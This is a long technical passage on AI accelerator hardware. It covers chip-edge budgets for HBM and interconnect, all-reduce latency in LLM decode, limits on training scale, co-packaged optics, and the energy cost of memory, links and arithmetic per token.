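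Other companies' experience mostly supports this criticism. The British chipmaker Graphcore also relied on large amounts of on-chip SRAM, but it struggled commercially and was sold in 2024. SambaNova combines SRAM with HBM and ordinary DRAM in its SN40L chip, and reportedly serves a 70-billion-weight model with 16 chips instead of hundreds.

Ma and Patterson work at Google, Davies and colleagues work at Nvidia, and both companies' main AI chips use HBM. The researchers' capacity arithmetic is correct and easy to check, but it does not show how much customers will pay for faster answers.

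Recent deals suggest that companies will pay a lot for inference hardware built around on-chip memory. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to take a non-exclusive licence to Groq's inference technology, and Groq's founder and core engineers moved to Nvidia. Patel and Singh cite a reported value of about $20 billion, which would make it the largest transaction in Nvidia's history. In January 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement worth more than $10 billion for 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028.

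OpenAI wants the Cerebras machines particularly for reasoning models, which generate a lot of intermediate text before they answer. A fully loaded pair of H100s can generate at most 43 tokens per second for each user, and at that rate 10,000 tokens of reasoning take almost four minutes. At the Groq system's 300 tokens per second, they take 33 seconds. That difference may justify a much higher cost per token when someone is waiting for the answer.

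## Links at the edge of the chip

Chips that share a model can combine their memory bandwidth, but they also have to exchange data. The links that carry this data connect at the edge of the die, where the memory interfaces also need space.

### The die edge as a budget

A lithography machine can print an area of at most about 26 by 33 mm in one exposure (Wu, Cao and colleagues, *MemExplorer*, 2026). A die of that size covers 858 square millimetres and has a perimeter of 118 mm. Designers usually give two of its four edges to memory and leave the others for links to other chips and to the host computer.

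A chip's perimeter grows more slowly than its area. Doubling the area of a square die makes room for twice as many arithmetic units but lengthens the edge by only 41%. Smaller transistors make the mismatch worse, because they fit more arithmetic units into the same area without lengthening the edge.

Wu and colleagues estimate how much edge each kind of memory takes up. The last column divides bandwidth by that length.

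| Memory | Edge (mm) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | GB/s per mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 chip (graphics memory) | 11 | 128 | 12 |
| LPDDR5X package (phone memory) | 4.1 | 77 | 19 |
| HBM3E stack | 11 | 1,000 | 91 |
| HBM4 stack | 15 | 2,000 | 133 |

HBM provides far more bandwidth per millimetre of chip edge than cheaper kinds of memory, which is a major reason accelerator makers pay for it. But HBM4's interface is physically about a third wider than HBM3E's, so fewer stacks fit along the edge of a die.

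According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*, Nvidia's Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks and two dies, each about as large as lithography allows. If the dies meet along a 26 mm edge and the stacks sit along the 33 mm edges, each long edge has room for two stacks, which together take up 30 mm. The four long edges therefore hold exactly eight stacks.

| Use of Rubin's edge | Length (mm) | Share | Bandwidth (TB/s) | GB/s per mm |
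|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 120 | 51% | 19.2 | 160 |
| Connection between the two dies | 52 | 22% | – | – |
| NVLink and other links | 52 | 22% | 3.0 (NVLink only) | 58 |
| Gaps beside the memory | 12 | 5% | – | – |

The NVLink figure counts both directions. Rubin's link to its CPU shares the same edge and adds about 0.9 TB/s, bringing the total to 75 GB/s per millimetre. The lengths are estimates based on typical interfaces, and the links may not fill their two edges, so their true density could be higher.

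At these densities, removing one HBM stack would reduce Rubin's memory bandwidth by 2.4 TB/s and make room for about 0.9 TB/s of NVLink. AMD's MI455X has 12 stacks, which by the same estimate would take up 180 mm of edge. Two full-size dies together have only 132 mm of long edge, so AMD has to use more dies, some of the short edges or narrower interfaces.

*Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) points out that a larger interposer does not help, because it adds wiring space around the processor but does not lengthen the processor's edge. The paper proposes removing the central GPU die and moving the processing into the memory stacks, so that bandwidth grows with the number of stacks.

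### What limits a SerDes link

Inside a chip, data moves over many parallel wires at moderate speed. A SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) transmitter packs this data into one fast stream of bits and sends it over a pair of wires. The receiver recovers the timing and puts the bits back onto parallel wires. Because space at the chip's edge is scarce, designers add bandwidth mainly by running each pair faster.

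Copper weakens fast signals more than slow ones, and the loss grows with distance. Circuits at both ends of a link can correct a limited amount of distortion, but they use power. Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, put the reach of a passive copper cable at about 1 metre when each pair of wires carries 224 Gb/s, and at tens of centimetres at 448 Gb/s. Longer links need retimers, chips that receive the signal and send out a clean copy, and these use additional power.

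A metre of cable is enough to connect the chips in one rack. An Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs contains about 5,000 copper cables totalling two miles, an average of 64 cm each. Connections between racks generally use optical fibre, with pluggable modules that convert electrical signals to light.

Those modules use a lot of energy. Madhavan and colleagues give about 5 picojoules per bit for passive copper and more than 20 for pluggable optics. A Rubin GPU sending at its full NVLink rate of 1.5 TB/s, or 12 trillion bits per second, needs about 60 watts over copper and at least 240 watts through pluggable modules. For 72 GPUs, the difference is about 13 kilowatts.

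### Memory bandwidth and link bandwidth

The table compares the H100 and Rubin. Link figures are for one direction.

| TB/s per GPU | H100 | Rubin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3.35 | 19.2 | 5.7× |
| NVLink, inside a group | 0.45 | 1.5 | 3.3× |
| Network, between groups | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4× |

The H100's network figure comes from the server specifications in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 0.45 TB/s counting both directions, or 0.225 TB/s each way. WWT, an NVIDIA partner, gives 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, or 0.2 TB/s, in its description of the system. The remaining 0.025 TB/s probably belongs to a data-processing card that four GPUs share.

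The H100's HBM is 7 times as fast as its NVLink and 67 times as fast as its network connection. On Rubin, the ratios are 13 and 96. The gap between arithmetic and NVLink has grown even faster. Dividing the dense 8-bit peak by the NVLink rate gives the link's ridge point, the number of FLOPs a chip must do per byte sent to reach that peak. It rose from about 4,400 on the H100 to 11,700 on Rubin.

The number of GPUs that NVLink connects has increased more than NVLink's speed. A standard H100 server connects 8 GPUs by NVLink, and a Rubin rack connects 72. Traffic that had to cross the slow network between H100 servers can often stay inside a Rubin rack.

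### The collectives in each layer

Engineers usually split a layer across chips by giving each chip some of the attention heads and a slice of the feed-forward matrices, the large weight matrices that follow attention. Each chip can work alone through the attention step, but the last matrix multiplication leaves it with only partial sums. The chips then perform an all-reduce, which adds the partial sums together and gives every chip the totals. The feed-forward step ends the same way, so an ordinary layer needs two all-reduces.

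Davies and colleagues count three collectives per layer for large groups of chips. Llama 3 405B has only 8 KV heads, so 128 chips cannot each take a whole one. The chips also divide the context, with each handling some of the earlier tokens, and the third collective combines their partial attention results.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips also send each token's activations to whichever chips hold its experts, then collect the results. If each chip instead holds complete layers, the chips exchange far less data, but each token still has to pass through all of them in turn, so this arrangement does not shorten a single user's wait.

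Erdil and Schneider-Joseph work out the minimum traffic for an all-reduce among N chips. For each output, every chip starts with one partial sum. At least N − 1 messages must pass before any chip has the total, and each of the other N − 1 chips must then receive at least one more. The minimum is therefore 2(N − 1) messages per output, or nearly two per chip.

In decode, these messages are small. Llama 3 405B has 16,384 activations per token between layers, so at 8 bits each chip receives about 33 KB in an all-reduce for one user. The transfer takes 0.07 microseconds at the H100's NVLink rate. The fixed delay is much longer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite about 1 microsecond for a single message over InfiniBand, a common network between servers, and a 2018 figure of about 10 microseconds for an all-reduce among eight GPUs on NVLink. Doubling the link bandwidth would shorten only the transfer,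 by 0.035 microseconds.

If the delay is 1.5 microseconds, transfer time equals it at about 20 tokens per pass on an H100 and 70 on Rubin. Prefill handles far more tokens than that. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each chip receives about 270 MB per all-reduce, which takes 0.6 milliseconds on an H100. Link bandwidth therefore matters most for prefill, training and decode with large batches, while delay matters most for decode with few users.

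Ma and Patterson argue that the designers of data-centre networks chose the wrong priorities for inference because they built the networks for training, where messages are large. They suggest layouts with fewer hops between chips, and chips that write small incoming messages straight to SRAM instead of HBM. They also suggest that a chip could stop waiting for a late message and use an earlier result or made-up data, if the answers remain good enough.

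### Llama 3 405B on 128 chips

Davies and colleagues modelled Llama 3 405B with 8-bit weights on 128 chips, each with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. For one user with a short context, the cache is negligible and the calculation has two main parts:

- Reading the weights takes 405 GB ÷ (128 × 4 TB/s) ≈ 0.79 milliseconds.
- Three collectives in each of 126 layers, at 1.5 microseconds each, take 0.57 milliseconds.

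The collectives raise the time per token to 1.36 milliseconds, which lowers the model's generation rate from about 1,260 tokens per second to about 740. The study reports 776 tokens per second. The difference seems to come from units, because counting a terabyte as 2⁴⁰ bytes instead of a trillion gives almost exactly 776.

The same calculation for other chips shows how the two parts interact. All figures are upper limits, in tokens per second, for one user on 128 chips.

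| Memory bandwidth per chip | 10 µs per collective | 1.5 µs | 0.2 µs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.35 TB/s (H100) | 210 | 660 | 980 |
| 4 TB/s (the study's chip) | 220 | 740 | 1,150 |
| 8 TB/s | 240 | 1,040 | 2,120 |
| 19.2 TB/s (Rubin) | 250 | 1,370 | 4,160 |
| Unlimited | 260 | 1,760 | 13,200 |

Replacing the H100's memory bandwidth with Rubin's makes generation only about a fifth faster when each collective takes 10 microseconds, but more than four times as fast when each takes 0.2 microseconds. Davies and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their own simulations, in which doubling or quadrupling their baseline bandwidth brought large gains, but further increases helped less and less because the chips spent more of each step synchronising.

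Using more chips can still be worthwhile when collectives are slow. Eight of the study's chips would take 12.7 milliseconds to read the weights, so they would generate about 79 tokens per second even if each collective took 0.2 microseconds. The 128-chip setup is faster unless each collective takes more than about 32 microseconds. It uses hardware less efficiently, though, since 16 times as many chips give one user about nine times the speed when each collective takes 1.5 microseconds.

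The 1.5-microsecond figure would be hard to achieve. Davies and colleagues based it on delays achieved by other fast chip-to-chip links, but 128 GPUs do not fit in a single H100 server or Rubin rack. Their formula also leaves out software overhead. A real system of this size would probably fall between the first two columns, where synchronisation takes up much of each step.

### How large a training run can grow

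Training also requires moving data between chips, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that this limits how large a run can get in a fixed time. They assume a three-month run, so doubling the FLOPs requires at least twice as many GPUs. The limit depends on whether those GPUs can divide the work without spending most of their time on communication.

Dividing a matrix multiplication among more GPUs raises the communication per FLOP because each GPU gets a smaller share. Tiles in SRAM behave the same way, since a smaller tile requires moving more data for each FLOP.

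The roofline test also works with the network in place of memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that a server of eight H100s needs a piece of the weight matrix at least 26,400 numbers on a side to keep its arithmetic units busy. The largest matrices in Llama 3 405B are 16,384 by 53,248, which is only about 25% more numbers than one such piece, so splitting them between two servers would leave the GPUs waiting for the network.

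Larger batches would give each GPU more work. But a training step averages the adjustments computed from all the text in its batch, and beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, more text hardly improves that average. In their simple formulas, the researchers assume batches of 4 million tokens and models with 100 layers, which have to run in order.

Those assumptions also set an absolute limit, however many GPUs a company buys:

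1. One training step runs at least 400 matrix multiplications in sequence, two per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. At a minimum of 9 microseconds each, including communication, a step takes 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months allow about 2.2 billion steps, or 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
3. At 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for the most efficient use of computing power, the model has 440 trillion weights.
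4. At 6 FLOPs per weight and token, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs.

Efficiency drops well before that. In the full simulation, utilisation on H100s fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when training runs reached 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, about 3,000 times the estimate for Llama 3 70B. On the older A100s, this happened at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. The H100 reached the limit at a slightly smaller scale because it has about three times the A100's arithmetic rate but only twice its network bandwidth.

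| H100s with | Efficient up to (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| Standard links | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

The simulation is optimistic in that it leaves out hardware failures and assumes that every expert receives an equal share of the tokens. However, its batch-size assumption, which matters more than anything else in the model, could be too pessimistic. If the critical batch size grows as fast as DeepSeek researchers reported in early 2024, the efficient limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOPs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that too hopeful, but they say the question has had little study.

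The prediction dates from late 2024, when the largest training runs used about 10²⁶ FLOPs, a hundredth of the 10²⁸ limit, and were growing by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, runs would not reach the limit until around the end of 2027, so the prediction is still untested.

Replacing the eight-GPU server in the simplified formula with a newer Rubin rack raises the bandwidth limit to about 5 × 10³¹ FLOPs. Delays would then reduce efficiency first, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs. This result is too high, because the formula treats the whole rack as one large GPU, and the full simulation of H100s with NVLink everywhere gave only 4 × 10²⁹ FLOPs. Even so, larger NVLink groups have probably raised the limit at least tenfold. Cost may stop companies first, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOPs would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

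### Larger groups and switches that add

Nvidia kept the maximum size of its NVLink group at 72 GPUs across its last two generations, Blackwell and Rubin, according to the networking news site Converge Digest. That is enough for many current models. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, and that many fit in one Rubin rack. The same number of H100s would need eight servers, and much of the expert traffic would cross the network at 50 GB/s per GPU.

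Switches can also do part of an all-reduce. Each GPU sends its partial sums to the switch, which adds them up and sends back the total. Each GPU then receives one number per output instead of nearly two, so the traffic at its die edge falls by about half. Nvidia's NVLink switches have supported this since the H100 generation. Ma and Patterson recommend it for inference because it also lowers the delay. If it halved the 1.5 microseconds in the Llama 3 405B example, the rate would rise from 740 to about 930 tokens per second without faster memory.

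### Optical links in the package

Pluggable optical modules sit at the front of a switch, so signals have to cross its circuit board electrically before they become light. Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the conversion into the same package as the switch chip, so the electrical path is much shorter and takes less power to drive.

TechNews' *每機櫃可省 3kW 功耗！Lambda 開箱輝達首款 CPO 交換器* (June 2026) reported that Nvidia had begun delivering its first CPO switches, the Quantum-X InfiniBand model, to customers including the cloud provider Lambda, and that they could save 3 kilowatts per rack. In November, Lambda announced that it had connected racks with more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the companies describe this as the first large-scale deployment running production AI work.

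Supply of CPO switches is still limited. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* reports that Nvidia has started shipping an Ethernet version to selected partners and that Broadcom is shipping its own switch in small numbers. Low manufacturing yields of the optical parts and a shortage of advanced packaging could slow the expansion. Some companies are hedging with near-packaged optics, which put the optical parts on the circuit board beside the package. James (2026) reports in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground* that analysts expect these products to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

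The switches in Lambda's deployment connect racks to each other. The GPUs still send their data through electrical SerDes, so this kind of CPO saves power in the network but leaves the die-edge budget unchanged. Nvidia also plans optical switches for the NVLink group itself. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that the roadmap raises bandwidth per rack from about 130 TB/s for Blackwell to more than 1,000 TB/s for Feynman, a generation after Rubin. A Rubin rack has 216 TB/s.

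Stacking the processor on top of an optical chip would ease the limit at the chip's edge, because the connections could spread over the whole area of the die. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) gives a density of 0.5 to about 1 Tb/s per square millimetre for one leading kind of optical transmitter and receiver, excluding the SerDes circuits. At that density, optics for Rubin's 3 TB/s of NVLink would take up 24 to 48 square millimetres, or 3 to 6% of one full-size die.

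Madhavan and colleagues cite Lightmatter's Passage, a product of this kind, which they say can give a GPU more than 8 TB/s counting both directions. That is over four times Blackwell's 1.8 TB/s but less than three times Rubin's. They put its energy use at 4.3 picojoules per bit, slightly less than copper's, and its reach at up to a kilometre.

The study also simulated prefill with four times the link bandwidth and fast groups of up to 1,152 GPUs. For a model similar to DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's B300, prefill was 2.2 to 2.9 times as fast as with electrical links, depending on prompt length. These are the best results from each set of tests, and jobs limited by arithmetic gained much less. The simulated gains for Rubin are probably too high, because the study assumed a network rate of 100 GB/s between racks, half of Rubin's rate.

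Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre in fibre, so a message crossing 100 metres spends half a microsecond in transit, a third of the 1.5 microseconds that Davies and colleagues allow for an entire collective. A group of chips spread over many racks could therefore speed up prefill and training but do little for a single user waiting for the next token.

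## FLOPS per watt and the energy of moving data

A chip uses energy to move data as well as to do arithmetic. Buyers often compare chips by peak FLOPS per watt, a figure that leaves out how much data a job moves.

### Peak FLOPS over rated power

The ratio divides peak FLOPS by rated power, the power that the electricity supply and cooling must be able to handle. For the H100 it is

989 TFLOPS ÷ 700 watts ≈ 1.4 TFLOPS per watt

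A watt is one joule per second, so this equals 1.4 trillion FLOPs per joule, or 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP.

Neither number describes a running job. Large 16-bit matrix multiplications reach about 720 TFLOPS, or about 1.0 TFLOPS per watt if the chip draws its full 700 watts. When generating text for one user with 16-bit weights, an H100 can do at most 3.35 TFLOPS, or 0.005 TFLOPS per rated watt, about 300 times less than the advertised figure.

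The real drop is somewhat smaller because a chip draws less than its rated power during decode. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, measured the energy that GPU boards used while generating text. One of them was the GH200, whose GPU belongs to the same generation as the H100. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, their results fit a simple formula:

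joules per token = 0.012 + 0.119 × GB of weights + 0.180 × GB of KV cache + 140 × seconds

The gigabytes and seconds are each token's share, so with 12 users each token accounts for a twelfth of the weights. If the H100 behaves similarly, reading weights at 3.35 TB/s draws about 400 watts, and the last term adds 140 watts. With a total of 540 watts instead of 700, FLOPS per watt falls by a factor of about 230 instead of 300. This is an extrapolation, since Niu and colleagues tested batches of 4 to 32.

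### One multiplication and its operands

The best-known comparison of the energy used by arithmetic and data movement comes from Mark Horowitz, who published figures in 2014 for chips made in a 45-nanometre process. Patel and Singh cite his range of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for reading 64 bits from DRAM, against a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) calculates that if an operation takes 4 picojoules, a read from on-chip cache takes 2.5 to 25 times as much energy and a DRAM read 325 to 650 times as much.

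The same paper gives 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit operation in a newer 7-nanometre process. Reading 64 bits takes about 1,300 picojoules from DDR5 and 250 to 450 from HBM. The ratio of read energy to operation energy has therefore grown to about 1,000 for DDR5, while for HBM it is roughly 190 to 340.

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses H100 figures of 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit Tensor Core FLOP and 11.68 picojoules per bit from HBM, based on microbenchmarks by Antepara and colleagues. The table applies these figures to one 16-bit weight. The link figures use the values given earlier of 5 picojoules per bit for copper and more than 20 for pluggable optics.

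| Step | Picojoules |
|---|---|
| One multiply-add in a Tensor Core | 1 |
| Reading the weight from HBM | 187 |
| Sending it to another chip over copper | 80 |
| Sending it through pluggable optics | over 320 |

The Tensor Core figure presumably includes reading the operands from registers or shared memory, since a Tensor Core cannot run without them. If so, accessing the nearest memory takes well under a picojoule per FLOP. Accessing larger SRAM takes more energy, about 2.5 to 25 picojoules for 16 bits based on Horowitz's cache figures. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the first TPU passes data from cell to cell in a grid to save the energy of reading a large SRAM.

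An H100 has to use each 16-bit weight about 180 times before the arithmetic takes as much energy as reading the weight from HBM. That is an arithmetic intensity of about 180 FLOPs per byte, below the chip's ridge point of 295. Memory bandwidth therefore no longer limits the speed of a job just above the ridge point, but HBM traffic still accounts for more than a third of the combined energy of arithmetic and HBM traffic.

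### The energy of an HBM read

Ma and Patterson list an HBM4 stack at 40 watts and 1,638 GB/s, which gives

40 ÷ (1,638 billion × 8) ≈ 3 picojoules per bit

The same calculation gives about 7 picojoules per bit for LPDDR5 and 29 for DDR5. HBM therefore uses the least energy per bit of the three, although a stack draws far more power than a DDR5 module because it moves 32 times as much data per second.

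Measurements suggest that 3 picojoules per bit is too low for a working system. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, ran a read-heavy test on three H200s. The memory drew 248 watts on average, about 35% of the GPU's 700-watt budget, while supplying 4.52 TB/s, which works out to 6.9 picojoules per bit.

| Estimate | Picojoules per bit | What it covers |
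|---|---|---|
| HBM4, Ma and Patterson | 3.1 | One stack, rough figure |
| HBM3E on the H200, Olgun and colleagues | 6.9 | Measured GPU memory power |
| HBM4, Olgun and colleagues | 6.2–6.7 | Model based on measured chips |
| H100, Vartziotis and colleagues | 11.7 | HBM access, from microbenchmarks |
| GH200, Niu and colleagues | 14.9 | Board energy that rises with weight traffic |

Much of the spread probably comes from what each estimate includes. A weight also passes through memory controllers, on-chip wiring and the L2 cache, and Niu and colleagues' coefficient can include some of the energy used for arithmetic on that weight.

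Most of the energy used in a memory access goes into moving bits rather than reading the memory cells. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialised in reasoning models, cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E. In its model, opening a row of cells accounts for 0.18 picojoules of that. Wiring adds 0.2 picojoules per millimetre, and each layer of the stack that a bit passes through adds 0.148 picojoules. The paper proposes a much smaller HBM device, with 768 MB and 256 GB/s, that would use 1.45 picojoules per bit but cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte.

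The values of the data also affect memory power, as they do in matrix multiplication. Olgun and colleagues tested 36 HBM2 chips and found that switching every signal on one internal bus raised power by 29% compared with keeping the signals constant. For a Llama 3.1 8B decode workload with random data, the chips drew 4.2 watts on average, while the simulator DRAMSim3 predicted 2.2 watts.

HBM4's lower voltages save little energy per bit once its pins run faster. In Olgun and colleagues' model, HBM4 at 8 Gb/s per pin uses almost the same energy per bit as HBM3E at 6.4 Gb/s, unless designers choose the lowest voltages. Power then rises almost in proportion to bandwidth. Rubin's 19.2 TB/s would take about 470 watts at Ma and Patterson's rate and about 1,030 watts at 6.7 picojoules per bit.

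### Memory energy for one token

Batching divides the energy of reading the weights among users. When two H100s run Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights and an average context of 1,536 tokens for a single user, they read 69.3 GB of weights and 0.25 GB of cache per token. With 350 users, the most the chips can hold, each token's share of the weights falls to 0.2 GB, but its cache read stays at 0.25 GB. The table multiplies these bytes by three of the estimates above.

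| | GB read per token | Joules at 3.1 pJ/bit | At 6.9 pJ/bit | At 11.7 pJ/bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user | 69.6 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 350 users, two H100s | 0.45 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| 850 users, one Rubin | 0.33 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.031 |

The arithmetic takes about 0.04 joules per token on an H100, assuming an 8-bit FLOP needs half the energy of a 16-bit one. For one user, that is at most about 2% of the energy memory uses. With a full batch, arithmetic and memory use similar amounts of energy, so more efficient multipliers start to matter.

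Long contexts limit the saving because users cannot share their caches. At 131,072 tokens, reading one user's cache takes 1.2 joules per token at 6.9 picojoules per bit, whatever the batch size.

### Tokens per joule in models and measurements

Tokens per second per watt is the same as tokens per joule. Davies and colleagues modelled it for Llama 3 70B with 4,096-token contexts. When per-user speed fell by about 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, tokens per joule rose nearly 30-fold. The study rounds the slowdown to 10%.

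These speeds correspond to going from 1 user to 32 on 128 chips. Total output rises by a factor of 32 × 0.93, or about 30, while power hardly changes because every processor die in the model draws 1 watt per square millimetre however busy it is. With one user, a real chip's matrix units would be almost idle and draw less power, so the real gain in output per watt is probably smaller than 30-fold.

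Niu and colleagues measured a narrower range. Across three models on the GH200 and the newer GB300, increasing the batch by a factor of 2 to 2.3 cut energy per token by 33 to 47%. Energy per token would have halved only if users had shared all of the energy use, which the caches prevent. Their formula predicted the average energy for new test conditions to within 4%. On the GB300, leaving out the time term raised the largest errors to between 28 and 35%, so bytes alone do not determine the energy.

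Slow software can also waste energy while lowering power, so a low power reading doesn't prove efficiency. With 12 users, Qwen2.5-7B on the GH200 used 0.323 joules per token at a context of about 6,000 tokens and 0.638 at about 14,000, while average power, calculated backward from the formula, fell from roughly 420 to 260 watts. The larger cache explains only about 0.08 joules of the increase in energy per token. Most of the rest came from longer steps, because the serving software appears to have switched to a slower way of launching work once contexts passed 8,192 tokens.

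The length of the answer matters too if the measurement includes the prompt. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, ran the small model Llama 3.2 1B on an H200, with 16 requests of about 4,000 prompt tokens each:

| Tokens generated per request | Joules per generated token | Joules per request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.46 | 74 |
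| 512 | 0.72 | 371 |

The longer answers look ten times as efficient per token, but each request used five times as much energy. Processing the prompts and starting generation used about 1,100 joules for the whole batch, and each further step used about 9.4 joules. Longer answers spread the initial energy use over more tokens without reducing it.

Batching also saves less energy per token when prompts are long. For 10-token answers, increasing the batch from 1 request to 16 cut energy per token by a factor of 6.3 with 512-token prompts, but only 1.17 with 4,000-token prompts. Prefill for a single long prompt already keeps the arithmetic units busy, so batching adds little.

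### Power at partial load

A service's load varies over the day, and a lightly used chip can still draw most of its full-load power. Jouppi and colleagues measured how power draw changed with load for the first TPU and two other processors of its time, all running an image network called CNN0. The power figures for the accelerators exclude the host computer.

| | Power at 10% load, as a share of full-load power |
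|---|---|
| TPU | 88% |
| Nvidia K80 | 66% |
| Intel Haswell | 56% |

At a tenth of its full load, the TPU did only about 11% as much work per joule as at full load. On LSTM1, a memory-bound program, it still drew 94% of its full-load power at a tenth of the load. "In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" attributes this to the chip's short design schedule, which left no time for many energy-saving features.

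Rated power was also a poor guide to efficiency. The TPU was rated at 75 watts but drew 40 when busy and 28 when idle. Its peak of 92 TOPS came to 1.2 TOPS per rated watt, but 2.3 per watt drawn when busy.

The advertised ratio can fall even as delivered performance per watt improves. The proposed redesign with faster memory would have lowered the server's peak TOPS per watt by 4%, because the peak stayed the same while the power budget rose slightly. In the researchers' model, delivered performance per watt rose from 17–34 times that of the Haswell server to 31–86 times.

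### Large jobs at the power limit

Peak FLOPS per watt is more useful for training and for prefill with long prompts. In these jobs the matrix units are busy enough to push the chip to its power limit, where it has to lower its clock. The running time is then roughly

time ≈ energy the job needs ÷ power limit

so at a given limit, a chip that uses less energy per FLOP finishes sooner.

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, multiplied two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in an 8-bit format on Nvidia's B200 at its 1,000-watt limit. Their program took 0.6% more clock cycles than the best version in Nvidia's library, but it used 5.6% less energy and finished 5.2% sooner. It saved energy mainly by moving less data, which let the chip hold a higher clock speed.

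With PyTorch's default program, data movement took 17.9% of the energy, even though the chip hid the delays behind arithmetic:

| Data movement | Share of total energy |
|---|---|
| Reading the L2 cache | 8.0% |
| Reading HBM | 3.8% |
| Crossing between the two dies | 3.1% |
| Delivering data to the SMs | 3.0% |

On-chip traffic thus used more energy than HBM in a job that the roofline test would classify as compute-bound. Across 60 matrix shapes, the new program was on average 4.9% faster than the library on the B200 and 6.6% faster on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with a 400-watt limit.

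Even for such jobs, measured FLOPS per watt is a better guide than the peak ratio, but the test must last long enough to show sustained performance. For the first few hundred milliseconds under load, the B200 could draw about 1,100 watts and ran 13 to 21% faster than it did later.

### Whole servers and data centres

An operator choosing hardware for text generation needs to know its tokens per joule for a stated model, format, prompt length, answer length and response speed. Speed matters because the pair of H100s compared earlier with Groq's chips uses about 15 joules per token when serving one Llama 3 70B user, but only about 0.09 when serving 350 users, each at less than half the speed.

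The operator's electricity bill also covers processors, ordinary memory, network cards and fans. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a set of tools for measuring inference power, finds that GPUs typically account for over 60% of total energy. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) puts the maximum draw of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, and the average draw of busy inference servers at around 70% of that. The average works out to about 890 watts per GPU, more than the GPU's own 700-watt rating. At that power, the two Llama figures become about 19 and 0.12 joules per token, before cooling.

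Leaving out the host's power can change an efficiency comparison considerably. The first TPU's server delivered 14 to 16 times the performance per watt of the K80 server with host power included, and 25 to 29 times without it. The second range is a fair measure of the accelerator, but the operator also pays for the host's power.

A site's power supply is fixed, so the useful figure for planning is the whole facility's output per watt. Nvidia's rating of a 100-megawatt Rubin data centre implies 40,000 GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the rest of the facility's power. The table compares this figure with the H100 server's maximum power draw.

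| Per watt | H100 server | Rubin data centre | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit dense TFLOPS | 0.78 | 1.6 | 2.1× |
| 8-bit dense TFLOPS | 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.5× |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2.6 | 7.7 | 2.9× |

The H100 column leaves out cooling, so the increases are probably somewhat larger than shown. Nvidia's headline figure for the Rubin site works out to 20 TFLOPS per watt, using sparse 4-bit arithmetic. An operator serving a memory-bound model on the same power supply should expect a gain closer to the 2.9-fold increase in bandwidth, plus whatever Rubin's larger memory adds by allowing bigger batches.

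## Measuring which limit holds, and relieving it

A specification sheet helps predict which limit will apply to a job, and a few timed runs can check the prediction.

### A diagnostic procedure

1. Calculate the shortest time each limit allows: FLOPs ÷ peak FLOPS, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth and, for a group of chips, bytes sent ÷ link bandwidth. The longest of these times is the bound.
2. Time the real job. Let it warm up first, repeat it in several separate sessions and take the median.
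3. Divide the bound by the measured time. If the result is close to 1, the calculation has probably found the right limit. If it is much lower, either something else takes up the time or the job moves more bytes than the calculation assumed.
4. Change one thing, run the job again and see whether the time moves.

Clock speed is a useful thing to change first. Halving it nearly doubles the time of a compute-bound job, but a memory-bound job slows much less because HBM runs on its own clock. (At very low clocks the on-chip data paths also slow down, so the test works best with moderate changes.)

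Batch size is harder to interpret. Doubling a small batch barely lengthens a decode step, whether the step spends its time reading weights or on software overhead. SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Memory bandwidth* gives the same warning about small batches. Changing the number format can tell the two cases apart, since 8-bit weights shorten the step only if reading weights was the bottleneck. Changing the number of chips tests the links between them. If doubling the number of chips barely shortens the step, collectives or other fixed delays probably take up much of it.

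| Limit | Symptoms | What helps |
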